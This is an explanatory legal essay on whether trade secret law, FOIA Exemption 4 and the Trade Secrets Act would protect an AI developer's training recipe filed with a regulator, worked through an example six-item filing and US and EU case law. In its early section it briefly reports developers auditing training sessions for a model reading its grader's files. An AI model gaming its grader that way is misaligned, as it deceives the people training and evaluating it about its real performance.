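# Legal confidentiality for trade secrets filed with regulators, and whether it is enough for AI training recipes

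## What is a training recipe, and how could filing it with a regulator harm its owner?

Governments supervise many industries by requiring companies to file technical information about their products. Pesticide makers, for example, must give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) research and test data before they can sell a product. Competitors could profit from much of this information, so legislators usually require officials to keep it confidential. Lawyers call the filing company the submitter.

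The same bargain could extend to companies that develop artificial intelligence. A developer's most sensitive technical document would be its training recipe, the full set of choices that produce a model: the data mixture, the architecture, the training schedule, the reinforcement learning tasks and rewards, and the order of the steps. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.) Whether a developer could reasonably trust a regulator with that document depends on what the law protects and from whom.

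### Why a regulator might ask for it

Suppose a government applies light rules to narrow AI systems and strict ones to autonomous agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision. A developer declares that its model is narrow and only completes lines of code. The regulator wants to know whether the developer trained it to plan, use tools and work unattended.

Watching a product in use is a weak test of an AI system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that a regulator has to understand how a system might act before it goes into operation. A single breach afterwards gives little idea of whether the system will do the same again. The finished model also doesn't reliably reveal how it was trained. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) examines how an outsider might detect that a particular task was part of a model's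 reinforcement learning. Tasks that the model could already do well tend to change it only slightly, so they leave little trace.

A summary might not be enough either. California's AB-2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that a developer can comply by stating that it filtered its data, without revealing the filter, and need not explain how it divided data between the early and late stages of training. That may be enough for consumers, but a summary such as "reinforcement learning on programming tasks" describes a code completer and an agent equally well. Their training differs in how many steps each task allowed, which tools the model had, and what earned the reward.

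Such detail can be extensive. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a technical report on one model, describes reinforcement learning across 147 environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises. Its developers audited 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions every one to three days. They searched for sessions in which the model had read its grader's files, and they reconstructed the model's work in the best sessions from each environment to see what it actually did. They checked every finding against the raw logs before acting on it. If the people who built the environments had to look that closely, a regulator would learn little about the training from a two-page description.

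Even a complete recipe is only the developer's claim about what it did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, discuss ways to check such claims, including re-running part of a declared workload. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) warns that a tamper-evident log can prove that nobody altered a training record later, but not that the claimed procedure produced it. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, combine quick fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional replays of its training. Their method can confirm whether particular data was used, but they tested it on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. All these checks need a declared account to compare with the evidence. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, conclude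 that, whatever the rule, much of the problem is identifying which models, data and code the developer used.

### The example filing

Imagine, then, that the regulator asks for the recipe and the developer files six items.

- (a) Architecture and size: the design of the neural network and the number of its parameters, the adjustable values that training sets.
- (b) Data mixture with sources: the share of the training data that came from each source, with the names of the websites, licensors and vendors.
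- (c) Reinforcement learning tasks and reward functions: the exercises on which the model practised and the code that scored its attempts.
- (d) Training schedule and settings: the order and length of the training stages, and numerical settings such as the size of each update.
- (e) Total compute: the number of arithmetic operations that the whole training run consumed.
- (f) Safety test results: the model's scores and behaviour on tests for dangerous abilities and conduct.

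The regulator in the example would turn to item (c) first. This is a problem for the developer because a competitor would probably turn to it first too, along with (b) and (d).

### What makes it a trade secret

Under the federal definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), almost any business or technical information can be a trade secret, including formulas, methods and code. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Until the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the definition referred to "the public" rather than to people who could profit. For a training recipe, those people are other AI developers, so a technique that every laboratory uses is not a trade secret, even if the public does not know it.

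State law is similar. According to the practitioners' guide *What Is a Trade Secret?*, 48 states and the District of Columbia have adopted some form of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law. The drafters' official comments, which the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) publishes with the act's text, extend protection to negative knowledge, such as costly research proving that a process will not work. A recipe implicitly contains much of this knowledge, since anyone who reads the final schedule can skip the failed experiments behind it.

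The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) defines a trade secret as information that is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Information can be secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components", so a training recipe could qualify as secret even if it combines a published architecture, public datasets and textbook methods.

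None of these laws stops a competitor from discovering the same recipe independently or working it out from a product it lawfully obtained. An owner who goes to court must also identify its secret with some precision, and "our training methods" would be too vague.

Regulators also protect confidential business information, a wider class that covers private commercial information whether or not it is a trade secret. The difference matters under the US Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The US Department of Justice explains in its guide to the Act that the clause on business records covers trade secrets and a much larger category of confidential commercial or financial information. For this purpose, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., defines a trade secret narrowly and requires a direct relationship to the process of making a product. It ruled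 that facts about an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets. By the same reasoning, items (b), (c) and (d) look like trade secrets, while the safety results in (f) describe the finished product and would probably have to qualify under the wider class.

### Why filing keeps a secret and publication ends it

Trade secret law requires only relative secrecy. The drafters of the Uniform Act considered controlled disclosure to employees and licensees compatible with it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court said that owners lose the property right if they disclose the secret to people with no obligation to protect it. By that test, disclosure to officials who have such an obligation does not end the right. EPA's confidentiality rules are consistent with this. They require a business to show that others could not reasonably have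 obtained the information by legitimate means without its consent, and government bodies do not count as others. The business still has to be careful about other disclosures. EPA (2017) asks companies that claim confidentiality how far they have disclosed the information to others, and with what precautions.

Publication, by contrast, is irreversible. In the preamble to the European Union's directive, the legislators acknowledged that the holder of a published secret cannot return to its earlier position. They added that a court should not enforce a ban on use once the information is in the public domain for reasons that the defendant did not cause. The owner can still use its own recipe, but the U.S. Supreme Court called such continued use irrelevant because the value of the property lay in exclusive access.

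A court can sometimes stop a mistakenly released secret from spreading, but only for a short time after the release. In *Myers v. Williams* (1993), a case the Department of Justice cites, officials mistakenly released a secret chemical formula to one person, and a federal court in Oregon issued a preliminary order forbidding that person to disclose it further. Such an order works when there is only one recipient, who has not yet shared the secret. It would do little for a training recipe already circulating online.

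### Five ways a filing can hurt its owner

Officials might lawfully release the recipe to the public, use it to help a competitor, share it with other parts of government and contractors, lose it to a leaker or thief, or use it as evidence against the developer. Ordinary trade secret law, which companies use to sue each other, offers limited protection against most of these harms. The European Union's trade secrets directive treats disclosure as lawful wherever other EU or national law requires or allows it. The directive also leaves in place any confidentiality duties that other laws impose on the authorities, so a developer that files a recipe has to look to those laws for protection.

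Public release would do the most damage, since every competitor would get the recipe at once. Requests for records are routine. In a 1994 Federal Register notice, EPA reported receiving more than 40,000 a year. In both the United States and the EU, the law on access to records has an exemption that protects the submitter. But legislators can decide that the public should see a class of information, as Congress did for pesticides in 1978, when it authorised the release of health, safety and environmental data even where that might reveal trade secrets. An owner in that position can still argue under constitutional law that the government has taken its property and owes it compensation.

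A regulator can also help a competitor without disclosing a company's filing to it. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the data in its pesticide filings, and EPA could consider such data when a later applicant sought approval, which saved that applicant the cost of the tests. Legislators deal with this through data exclusivity, a period in which a regulator may not use one company's data to approve a competitor's product without permission. Congress set this period at ten years for new active ingredients in pesticides. Data exclusivity also has a basis in international trade law, since Article 39 of the TRIPS agreement, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Legal framework*, obliges states to protect data that companies submit to governments. An AI regulator that did not approve models one by one would have less occasion to reuse a file in this way, but an official who had read one developer's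 item (c) could use that knowledge to give another developer better advice.

Many official readers may have access to a filing. Under EPA's rules, the chair of a congressional committee or subcommittee can obtain confidential business information by written request, unless a statute forbids it. The company normally gets ten days' notice, unless the committee asks in writing that it get none. Other federal agencies must generally promise in writing not to disclose the material further, but the rule does not require such a promise from Congress. Contractors may use the material only as their contracts permit. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) lists no amendment to the sharing rule after 1985. The law on sharing comes mostly from the regulator's own statute and regulations, so a developer would need to read them closely.

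Criminal law and staff discipline are the main protections against leaks and theft. An EPA employee who wrongly discloses business information risks dismissal, and prosecution if the act was wilful. Leaks and theft are also the one harm that ordinary trade secret law is well suited to address, because theft, bribery and espionage are improper means of acquiring a secret. But all these measures apply only after a leak or theft, and they may not reach a foreign intelligence service. Recipes are also easy to carry away. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has said some algorithmic secrets are worth $100 million, though they may be only a few lines of code, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats*. He was urging the government to do more against espionage, so the figure is an interested party's estimate.

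Finally, the filing may incriminate its owner. EPA may give business information to the Justice Department for use in investigating or prosecuting violations related to EPA's work, and it need not notify the company. A federal court can also order disclosure. Item (b) might reveal that a developer used data it had no right to use, and item (f) that it knew of a danger before release. Confidentiality law offers little protection against this, because it restricts who may read a document, not what an authorised reader may conclude from it. Only procedural rules, or a statute limiting what officials may use a filing for, would help. Developers will see this as a defect when deciding how much to write down, though the public may not, because catching violations is one reason to require filings.

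### Compelled, voluntary, or only shown

A recipe's protection also depends on whether the developer had to submit it. Under *§ 2.201 Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a submission to EPA is voluntary only if the agency had no statutory or contractual power to require it and no law made it a condition of a benefit such as a permit, licence or registration. By that definition, a recipe that a developer had to file before selling its model would be compelled, while one it shared with a government testing team out of goodwill would be voluntary.

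Under EPA's rules as of 2004, a company that was required to file information had to show that disclosure would probably cause substantial harm to its competitive position. A company that filed voluntarily could instead show that disclosure would probably make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future. In constitutional law, "voluntary" can have the opposite sense. The U.S. Supreme Court described Monsanto's filings as a "voluntary submission" in exchange for the economic advantages of registration, although Monsanto could not sell its pesticides without them. The same filing can therefore count as compelled under EPA's rules and as voluntary when its owner asks for compensation.

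A regulator might also read the recipe on the developer's premises and leave without a copy. EPA's definition of business information generally covers only what the agency possesses in recorded form, so if the recipe stays with the developer, officials have no file to release, forward or lose. The inspector's notes could still be disclosed or lost, and the inspector could reveal details from memory.

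## Could a competitor or journalist obtain the recipe under the US Freedom of Information Act?

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a US federal agency must release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The Act treats reporters and rival companies alike, and it covers documents that companies filed as well as those that officials wrote. Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* cites research which found that profit-seeking requesters have crowded out the journalists for whom Congress largely designed the Act. A developer that filed its training recipe could expect requests from both journalists and competitors. Exemption 4, the clause on business records, would probably decide whether those requests succeeded.

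### How a request proceeds

A recent dispute over workforce data went through most of the usual steps. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit news organisation, asked the Department of Labor for reports in which federal contractors counted their employees by job category, sex and race. The department notified the contractors and gave them a chance to object. It released the reports of contractors that did not object and withheld 16,755 reports from 4,141 that did. The Center then sued. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order to release the reports, in an opinion by Judge Johnstone (*Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor*, 2025).

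In court the agency has to justify what it withheld, and the judges decide the question afresh. They rarely hold a trial. The agency files sworn statements, often with an index of the withheld documents, and the judges check whether these explain in reasonable detail why the exemption applies. Officials may not know how a competitor would use a document, so the submitter often supplies that evidence. A company that does nothing risks disclosure, as happened to the contractors whose reports were released after they ignored the Labor Department's notice. In *CREW v. DOJ* (2023), Judge Pillard found that the Bureau of Prisons, which had filed no statements from its suppliers, had not adequately explained why it withheld their names.

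These disputes can take years. One environmental group made a request in July 2023 and got a ruling in August 2026. A science writer made a request in December 2016, and his appeal did not end until August 2022. The delay gives an AI developer some protection, since a three-year-old recipe may have lost much of its value.

### Is the recipe a trade secret?

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "commercial or financial information obtained from a person and ...". Courts treat these as two separate categories. The trade secret category is simpler for a submitter, because once a document qualifies, judges need not ask whether it is also commercial and confidential. The second category covers other confidential commercial or financial information that came from outside the federal government.

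FOIA's narrow definition of a trade secret comes from a dispute over medical devices. In 1979 a consumer health group asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for reports of complications from the artificial lenses that surgeons implant after removing cataracts. The FDA took its definition of a trade secret from the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of the law. That definition covered almost any undisclosed information that gives a business an advantage, and Judge Edwards (1983) rejected it in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration*. The court held that a trade secret under FOIA is a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process or device that a business uses for the "making, preparing, compounding, or processing of trade commodities" and that is the end product of innovation or substantial effort. It must also relate directly to the productive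 process.

The court chose the narrow definition partly because the broad one made the confidential branch redundant. At the hearing, the government's lawyer could not name any information that would fall under that branch alone. The Restatement's broad definition was also written for a different problem, employees and others who betray a business's confidence. Another appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, has since adopted the narrow definition, and the FDA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2013), now follows it closely.

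Items (c) and (d) of the example filing fit this definition well, because the developer uses the tasks, rewards and schedule to make its model. None of these cases involved an AI model, and a requester could argue that a model customers use only over the internet is not a "trade commodity". But a ruling from August 2026 suggests that judges can interpret "productive process" broadly.

That case concerned Brazen Beef, a brand that Tyson Foods launched in 2023 and marketed as climate-friendly. To get its label approved, Tyson gave the Food Safety and Inspection Service a production plan and a method for calculating greenhouse gas emissions. The Environmental Working Group requested the method and the plan's table of emissions sources. It argued that these only assessed the beef's climate impact and were tangential to producing it. Judge Amit Mehta disagreed, in an opinion that appears in LAW.co's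 *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). Tyson could not sell beef under that label without the calculations, so he treated them as part of making the product. He contrasted them with data on a finished product's safety or efficacy.

The reward functions in item (c) resemble Tyson's calculations. The developer scores a model's attempts in order to change the model, and without the scores there would be no product of that kind. This answers a requester who might say that the scoring code only evaluates the model. Even a safety test from item (f) might qualify if the developer used it to guide further training, though most of the results only describe the finished product.

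Item (b) is harder. The proportions in a data mixture are much like a formula, and the Department of Justice cites a case in which a court protected the quantity of menthol in each brand of cigarette. Protection for the names of the data sources is less certain. Edwards drew on older decisions that treated sources of supply as a collateral business matter, outside the productive process. Another court refused to treat the common names of inert pesticide ingredients as trade secrets, because they did not disclose the product's formula. A 2018 decision about organic dairies, which Judge Mehta found similar to Tyson's case, supports the developer. The court protected the dairies' "sourcing inputs" because each dairy had developed its own through an iterative process. A developer that had tested hundreds of datasets before choosing its mixture could make the same argument.

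The architecture in item (a) would probably qualify if the developer described it in detail. Courts have protected technical blueprints, even those of an aircraft that first went into production in 1935. They have refused to protect general facts about a product's physical characteristics, and a bare parameter count looks more like that kind of fact. Total compute, item (e), reveals little about how to build a model, so it would probably have to be protected under the confidential branch.

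### What makes information confidential

FOIA does not define "confidential", and courts have changed how they interpret it, as the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling in Food Marketing Institute* describes. In some early cases, courts asked whether the government had promised to keep the information secret. In 1974, in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., instead held that information was confidential if disclosing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in the future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position.

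In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, the same court kept this test for information that companies had to file. For voluntary filings, it adopted an easier test, which required the submitter to show only that it did not customarily disclose such information to the public.

The Supreme Court discarded the 1974 test in a case about food stamps. The Argus Leader, a newspaper investigating possible fraud, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each participating shop had received from the programme over five years. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a two-day trial with expert witnesses, a district judge found the predicted competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the amounts. The department did not appeal, but the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, took over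 the case and brought it to the Supreme Court.

In June 2019 the Court ruled 6–3 for the grocers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that "confidential" meant "private" or "secret" when Congress passed FOIA in 1966, and still does. He found no mention of substantial competitive harm in the dictionaries or early cases. The Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

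This made it much easier for submitters to show that their information is confidential. For its recipe to count as confidential, a developer now has to prove how it handles the recipe, which it knows, and no longer has to prove how release would affect its market position. Tyson met the requirement by showing that only a small working group and consultants who had signed confidentiality agreements had seen its documents. The environmental group objected that Tyson had drawn on public methods, but Judge Mehta replied that the company had adapted them to its own production and kept the result secret. A recipe that combines published techniques could survive the same objection.

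### Must the government promise secrecy?

The Court did not decide whether an assurance of privacy is necessary, because the Department of Agriculture had long promised one in its regulations. The Department of Justice still advises agencies to consider whether they gave one. An agency can give an assurance expressly, in a regulation or website notice, or implicitly, through a history of protecting similar material. If the agency instead tells submitters that it will publish what they file, the information stops being confidential when they submit it.

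A general promise of openness does not have that effect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two fatal crashes, then allowed it to fly again in 2020. The passengers' group Flyers Rights asked for the documents behind that decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. The group argued that Boeing could no longer expect confidentiality because the FAA's head had promised transparency to Congress and Boeing's chief executive had promised an "open book". Judge Tatel (2023), in *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration*, found that these remarks fell far short of an explicit statement that the FAA would release the documents. A standing FAA order also forbade staff to release applicants' proprietary data without written permission.

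The Boeing case is the closest precedent for the example filing, since Boeing had given a safety regulator detailed technical files to get a product approved. It does not settle whether information counts as confidential when the regulator has not promised to keep it secret. District courts in Washington, D.C. have not required such a promise for voluntary submissions, and Judge Mehta treated Tyson's label application as voluntary. A developer that had to file its recipe could not rely on those rulings as easily. It could still argue that the same rule should apply, because the Supreme Court, when it rejected the older tests, saw no good reason to give "confidential" two different meanings. A regulation promising confidentiality would make that argument unnecessary.

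### The foreseeable-harm rule

Congress had meanwhile passed the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016 because it was concerned that agencies were overusing the exemptions. Under the Act's foreseeable-harm rule, an agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law, such as the Trade Secrets Act, prohibits disclosure. The rule applies to requests made after 30 June 2016. The Argus Leader had made its request earlier, so the Supreme Court did not have to consider the rule.

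Courts disagree about which interest Exemption 4 protects. In 2019, a district court in northern California concluded that it protects confidentiality itself. On that reading, every disclosure of confidential information causes the relevant harm, so the rule changes nothing. The same year, a district court in Washington, D.C., decided that the agency had to show genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests.

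The Second Circuit, which covers New York and two neighbouring states, was the first appeals court to choose between them. Charles Seife, a science writer, had asked for clinical study reports on Exondys 51, a drug for a fatal muscle disease. The FDA's reviewers had unanimously opposed approval because of deficiencies in the studies, but a senior official overruled them. In *Seife v. FDA*, Judge Chin (2022) held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, so the agency can withhold information only if it foresees harm to those interests. He reasoned that the 2016 rule would add nothing if confidentiality alone were enough.

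Seife still lost. The court did not require a measurable fall in the information's value. The manufacturer, Sarepta, explained that competitors could use the reports to shorten their own research, design trials against its drug or predict its next steps. One of Seife's own experts conceded that the results had a "small incremental value to competitors". The court added that, in a highly competitive industry, a benefit to competitors necessarily harms the company that did the work. A developer could probably meet this standard for most of its recipe.

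Not all other courts have followed. A New York district court applied the same definition in 2023, according to the Department of Justice's summary, *Smolen v. FAA* (2023). Judge Mehta also looked for specific commercial harm, and found that competitors would reverse-engineer Tyson's programme without paying for the research. Tyson had agreed, in settling another lawsuit, to stop making certain climate claims for five years unless experts substantiated them, but this did not change the result. The appeals court in Washington decided the Boeing case without mentioning the rule, and the Ninth Circuit left the issue open in 2025. A requester can sue where it lives, where the agency keeps the records or in Washington, so the developer cannot choose the court.

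The rule could matter more as a recipe ages, because the recipe for a model that its developer has retired may be of little use to a competitor. Judges assess an agency's decision as of the date the agency made it, so a recipe would not lose protection merely because a lawsuit dragged on. But a journalist could file a new request a few years later, and to withhold the recipe, the agency would then have to foresee harm from releasing an older document.

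A strong public interest in the information does not change the result. Chin acknowledged that the dispute inside the FDA was concerning but found no exception in FOIA for disclosures that would serve public health. *Food Marketing Institute*, a Yale Journal on Regulation analysis of the 2019 decision, contrasts this with FOIA's privacy exemptions, under which judges weigh an individual's privacy against the public interest. It also describes *Teich v. FDA*, a 1990 case in which a district judge did a similar balancing under Exemption 4. He concluded that the benefit of releasing a manufacturer's animal studies on breast implants far exceeded the negligible competitive harm. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the later decisions.

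### What counts as commercial

Since 2019, requesters have had less to gain from disputing whether information is confidential, and some have instead disputed whether it is "commercial". The leading example is the Bureau of Prisons case, in which Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, asked about the government's purchases of pentobarbital, a drug used in executions. The Bureau refused to name its suppliers because they might lose business as a result of public hostility.

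Pillard rejected this reasoning because information must be commercial "in and of itself", meaning that it concerns the exchange of goods or services or the making of a profit. Commercial consequences are not enough. Otherwise, a company and an agency could agree to hide almost anything that might attract criticism. The court sent the case back for a better explanation, without deciding whether a business's name could ever qualify as commercial.

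In the Ninth Circuit's workforce case, Johnstone wrote that information can be commercial because its owner made it to be bought and sold, or because it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. The workforce reports met neither description. Allied Universal, a security company, objected that it sells hours of guards' time, so the number of its guards reveals how much it can supply. The court replied that headcount was only one of several factors behind sales and profits, along with schedules, wages and overheads. It noted that courts have accepted as commercial such information as prices, customer lists, supply chains and descriptions of products on sale.

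### The duty to release separable parts

An agency must release any part of a document that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Technical files often contain little that can be separated. In the Boeing case, the FAA convinced the judges that finer redaction would have left only fragments that were meaningless out of context. A Boeing paralegal stated that even the tables of contents were a roadmap to the company's methods. Judges also presume that an agency has separated the material properly unless the requester offers evidence that it has not.

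The regulator's own writing can be exempt too. Flyers Rights argued that the FAA's own comments were not "obtained" from Boeing. Tatel answered that the exemption still applies where such comments would reveal a company's information, but that agencies can often release part of them. For the example filing, a journalist might therefore obtain an official's conclusion that a developer had trained its supposed code completer to act as an agent, with the technical evidence blacked out.

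### The six items under the tests

The agency would probably withhold items (c) and (d) in full. They look like trade secrets, and if a judge disagreed, they would still be commercial information that the developer keeps private. The harm from disclosure is also easy to foresee, since a competitor could copy the tasks, rewards and schedule without paying for the experiments behind them. For the same reasons, the agency would probably withhold the proportions in item (b) and a detailed architecture in item (a), unless the developer had already published them.

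It is doubtful whether the names of the data sources in item (b) could be withheld. After the CREW decision, the names would not count as commercial just because their release would expose the developer to criticism or lawsuits from the owners of the data. The developer would have a better argument that the list reveals its supply chain and shows competitors which sources are worth buying. Even then, it could not claim confidentiality for any source it had already named publicly, for instance in the training data summary that California requires.

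Total compute, item (e), is doubtful as well. In the Ninth Circuit a requester could compare it to the number of security guards, as one factor among several that affect what the developer can sell. The developer could answer that compute is a large part of what the product cost to make. It could also argue that the figure would help competitors to work out other parts of the recipe. For a common type of language model, engineers estimate the compute of the main training stage with a simple formula:

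compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters whose main training stage took 6 × 10²⁴ operations was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments in the training data. Anyone who knows two of these numbers can estimate the third, so releasing compute together with the parameter count from item (a) would reveal the approximate size of the dataset. The Bureau of Prisons made a similar argument when it withheld drug quantities and expiry dates that might have identified its suppliers. Pillard accepted that such a theory could work but required a detailed explanation of how the terms would identify a supplier. An agency holding the training figures would likewise have to set out the calculation and explain why a competitor would benefit from knowing the dataset's size.

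The safety results in item (f) would probably count as commercial, as Edwards found for the health and safety data that lens manufacturers needed to get marketing approval. They would also be confidential if the developer had kept them private. The foreseeable-harm rule is a greater obstacle to withholding them. Detailed results might show a competitor how the developer tests its models or where it is weak, but a bare statement that the model failed a test for dangerous abilities would mostly embarrass the developer and put off customers. Judge Mehta found enough competitive harm in Tyson's case that he did not decide its separate claim of reputational harm, so his ruling gives little guidance on whether such harm would be enough. The agency would probably withhold the test details, but it is uncertain whether it would withhold the overall results.

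### Does the exemption hide too much?

Varadarajan argues that the 2019 decision defers too much to companies' habits of secrecy, at the expense of people trying to expose health risks and failures of oversight. The Boeing case gives this argument some support. Boeing had admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that it deceived the FAA about software that played a part in the crashes, but outside experts still could not see most of the evidence the FAA relied on when it let the aircraft return to service. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part in 2019, feared that the public would lose information for reasons such as "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". A Senate bill to restore the substantial-harm test failed. Varadarajan now hopes that courts will narrow the exemption by following the CREW and Seife decisions.

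The argument for the present test is that companies need certainty before they file. The Supreme Court suggested in 2019 that Congress may have wanted to give companies enough assurance to cooperate and supply vital information. Varadarajan accepts that companies have legitimate interests in keeping valuable information from competitors. Under the 1974 test, the court in the grocers' case had to hold a trial with expert witnesses to establish how release would affect the shops, and even Breyer considered the "substantial" standard too strict. The present test is more predictable, but officials still have some choice because Exemption 4 allows them to withhold information without requiring them to.

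The disagreement matters less for a training recipe than either side's arguments might suggest. The tasks, rewards, schedule and data proportions would probably have qualified as confidential under the 1974 test too, because a competitor could save so much by copying them. A return to that test would mainly put the compute figure and the safety results at risk of disclosure. Journalists have good reason to want both, and a competitor could not build a model from either.

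## What stops US officials from releasing or sharing the recipe anyway?

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold a training recipe but doesn't require it to, so officials don't violate FOIA by releasing the recipe. A developer that wants to stop them has to rely on a prohibition in some other law.

### Chrysler's two arguments

The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979). As a government contractor, Chrysler had to report on its workforce and equal-opportunity programmes. In May 1975 a defence agency told Chrysler that outsiders had requested documents about its plant in Newark, Delaware. Chrysler objected, but the agency said it would release the documents in five days, and Chrysler sued on the fifth day.

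Chrysler argued that Exemption 4 required the agency to keep the documents secret. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for a unanimous Court, replied that the exemptions only limit an agency's duty to disclose. FOIA lets judges order the release of wrongly withheld records, but not block a release. He contrasted it with the Privacy Act of 1974, in which Congress did require agencies to withhold personal records from most outsiders. FOIA alone therefore lets the agency decide whether to protect a company's secrets.

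Chrysler also relied on the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose business information without legal authority. The Court held that companies cannot sue under that law either, because nothing in it suggests that Congress meant to allow private suits. But they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. It lets judges set aside a decision that is "not in accordance with law", including a release that violates the Trade Secrets Act. Lawyers call this a reverse-FOIA suit because the submitter asks a court to keep records secret.

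### Whom the Trade Secrets Act binds

The Act comes from an 1864 tax law, which Congress re-enacted several times, mainly because it worried about careless or corrupt revenue agents. The current text, *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (U.S. Code, 2021), covers information that "concerns or relates to" a company's trade secrets, processes, operations or style of work, and certain financial data. That wording would cover most of the example filing.

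In Chrysler's case the government argued that the Act only punishes leaks by individual employees and does not restrict disclosures that an agency officially approves. The Court disagreed, so the Act also binds the head of an agency. Apart from federal officers and employees, the Act covers only a few groups, such as people acting for the federal housing finance regulator and private-sector staff assigned to an agency under a particular exchange programme. It does not cover an ordinary contractor that stores or analyses the regulator's files.

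An offender faces up to a year in prison, a fine and removal from office. The maximum fine was $1,000 until 1996 and is now $100,000 under the general federal schedule for offences of this grade. According to the Department of Justice's archived manual *Protection Of Government Property*, prosecutors must prove that the official knew the information was confidential, meaning that a law, regulation or official policy forbade its disclosure. An official who released a recipe by accident would not have committed this crime.

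Prosecutions under the Act are rare. *Disclosure of confidential information generally*, a page from TRAC, a data clearinghouse at Syracuse University, counts two in fiscal year 2026, which had not ended when TRAC published the figure. Those two may not have involved trade secrets, since the Act also covers personal financial information. Officials may seldom leak, or prosecutors may seldom pursue them. Either way, the Act probably matters more to a developer as grounds for a reverse-FOIA suit than as a threat of prison.

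### When is disclosure "authorized by law"?

The Act forbids only disclosures that are "not authorized by law". A release that FOIA requires is authorised, so the Act gives no extra protection to a recipe that falls outside every FOIA exemption. An agency's own regulation can also authorise disclosure if it meets three conditions set by the U.S. Supreme Court. It must be a substantive rule that affects people's rights, Congress must have given the agency power to make rules of that kind, and the agency must have followed the required procedure, which normally means publishing a proposal and inviting comments.

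The agency had relied on a Labor Department regulation that allowed the release of exempt records if this served the public interest. The regulation failed because the department had issued it without formal notice and comment, and because none of the statutes behind it showed that Congress had considered the disclosure of business secrets. The department also invoked a general law that lets agency heads manage their own records, but the Court called this a "housekeeping statute" that could not override the Trade Secrets Act.

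An AI regulator could avoid both mistakes. Congress need not mention trade secrets specifically, as long as a court can reasonably conclude that the power it granted was meant to cover the regulation. If a future AI statute required the regulator to inform the public about dangerous training methods, a properly made rule under it might authorise the release of item (c), the reinforcement learning tasks and rewards. The developer could comment on the proposed rule, but it might already have filed its recipe by then.

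### Does the Act cover everything in Exemption 4?

For decades the appeals court in Washington treated the Trade Secrets Act as at least as broad as Exemption 4, so an agency had to withhold any document within the exemption unless a statute or regulation authorised its release. The appeals court in Chicago took a narrower view in 1984. According to the Department of Justice's *Exemption 4*, that court thought Congress had almost certainly meant to protect only secrets whose disclosure could be devastating to their owners.

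In 2019 the Supreme Court widened the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for confidential business information by redefining "confidential", but the Trade Secrets Act may not have widened with it. The Ninth Circuit noted this uncertainty in 2022 but did not need to resolve it. The Trade Secrets Act would probably cover the developer's tasks, rewards and schedule even if read narrowly. It might not cover total compute and the safety results, in which case officials could choose whether to withhold or release them.

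Courts have also yet to resolve a circularity between the foreseeable-harm rule and the Trade Secrets Act. The rule does not apply where another law prohibits disclosure, and the Act does not apply where another law authorises it. Suppose a journalist requests the recipe for a model retired years ago, and releasing it would no longer harm the developer. The journalist could argue that the rule authorises the release, and the developer could argue that the Act prohibits it. The trial judge in Seife's case about the muscle disease drug did not rule on the Trade Secrets Act because the agency had shown foreseeable harm.

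### From marking to lawsuit

A developer can prepare its defence by marking the confidential pages when it files. Marking also makes it harder for an official who releases those pages to deny knowing that they were confidential.

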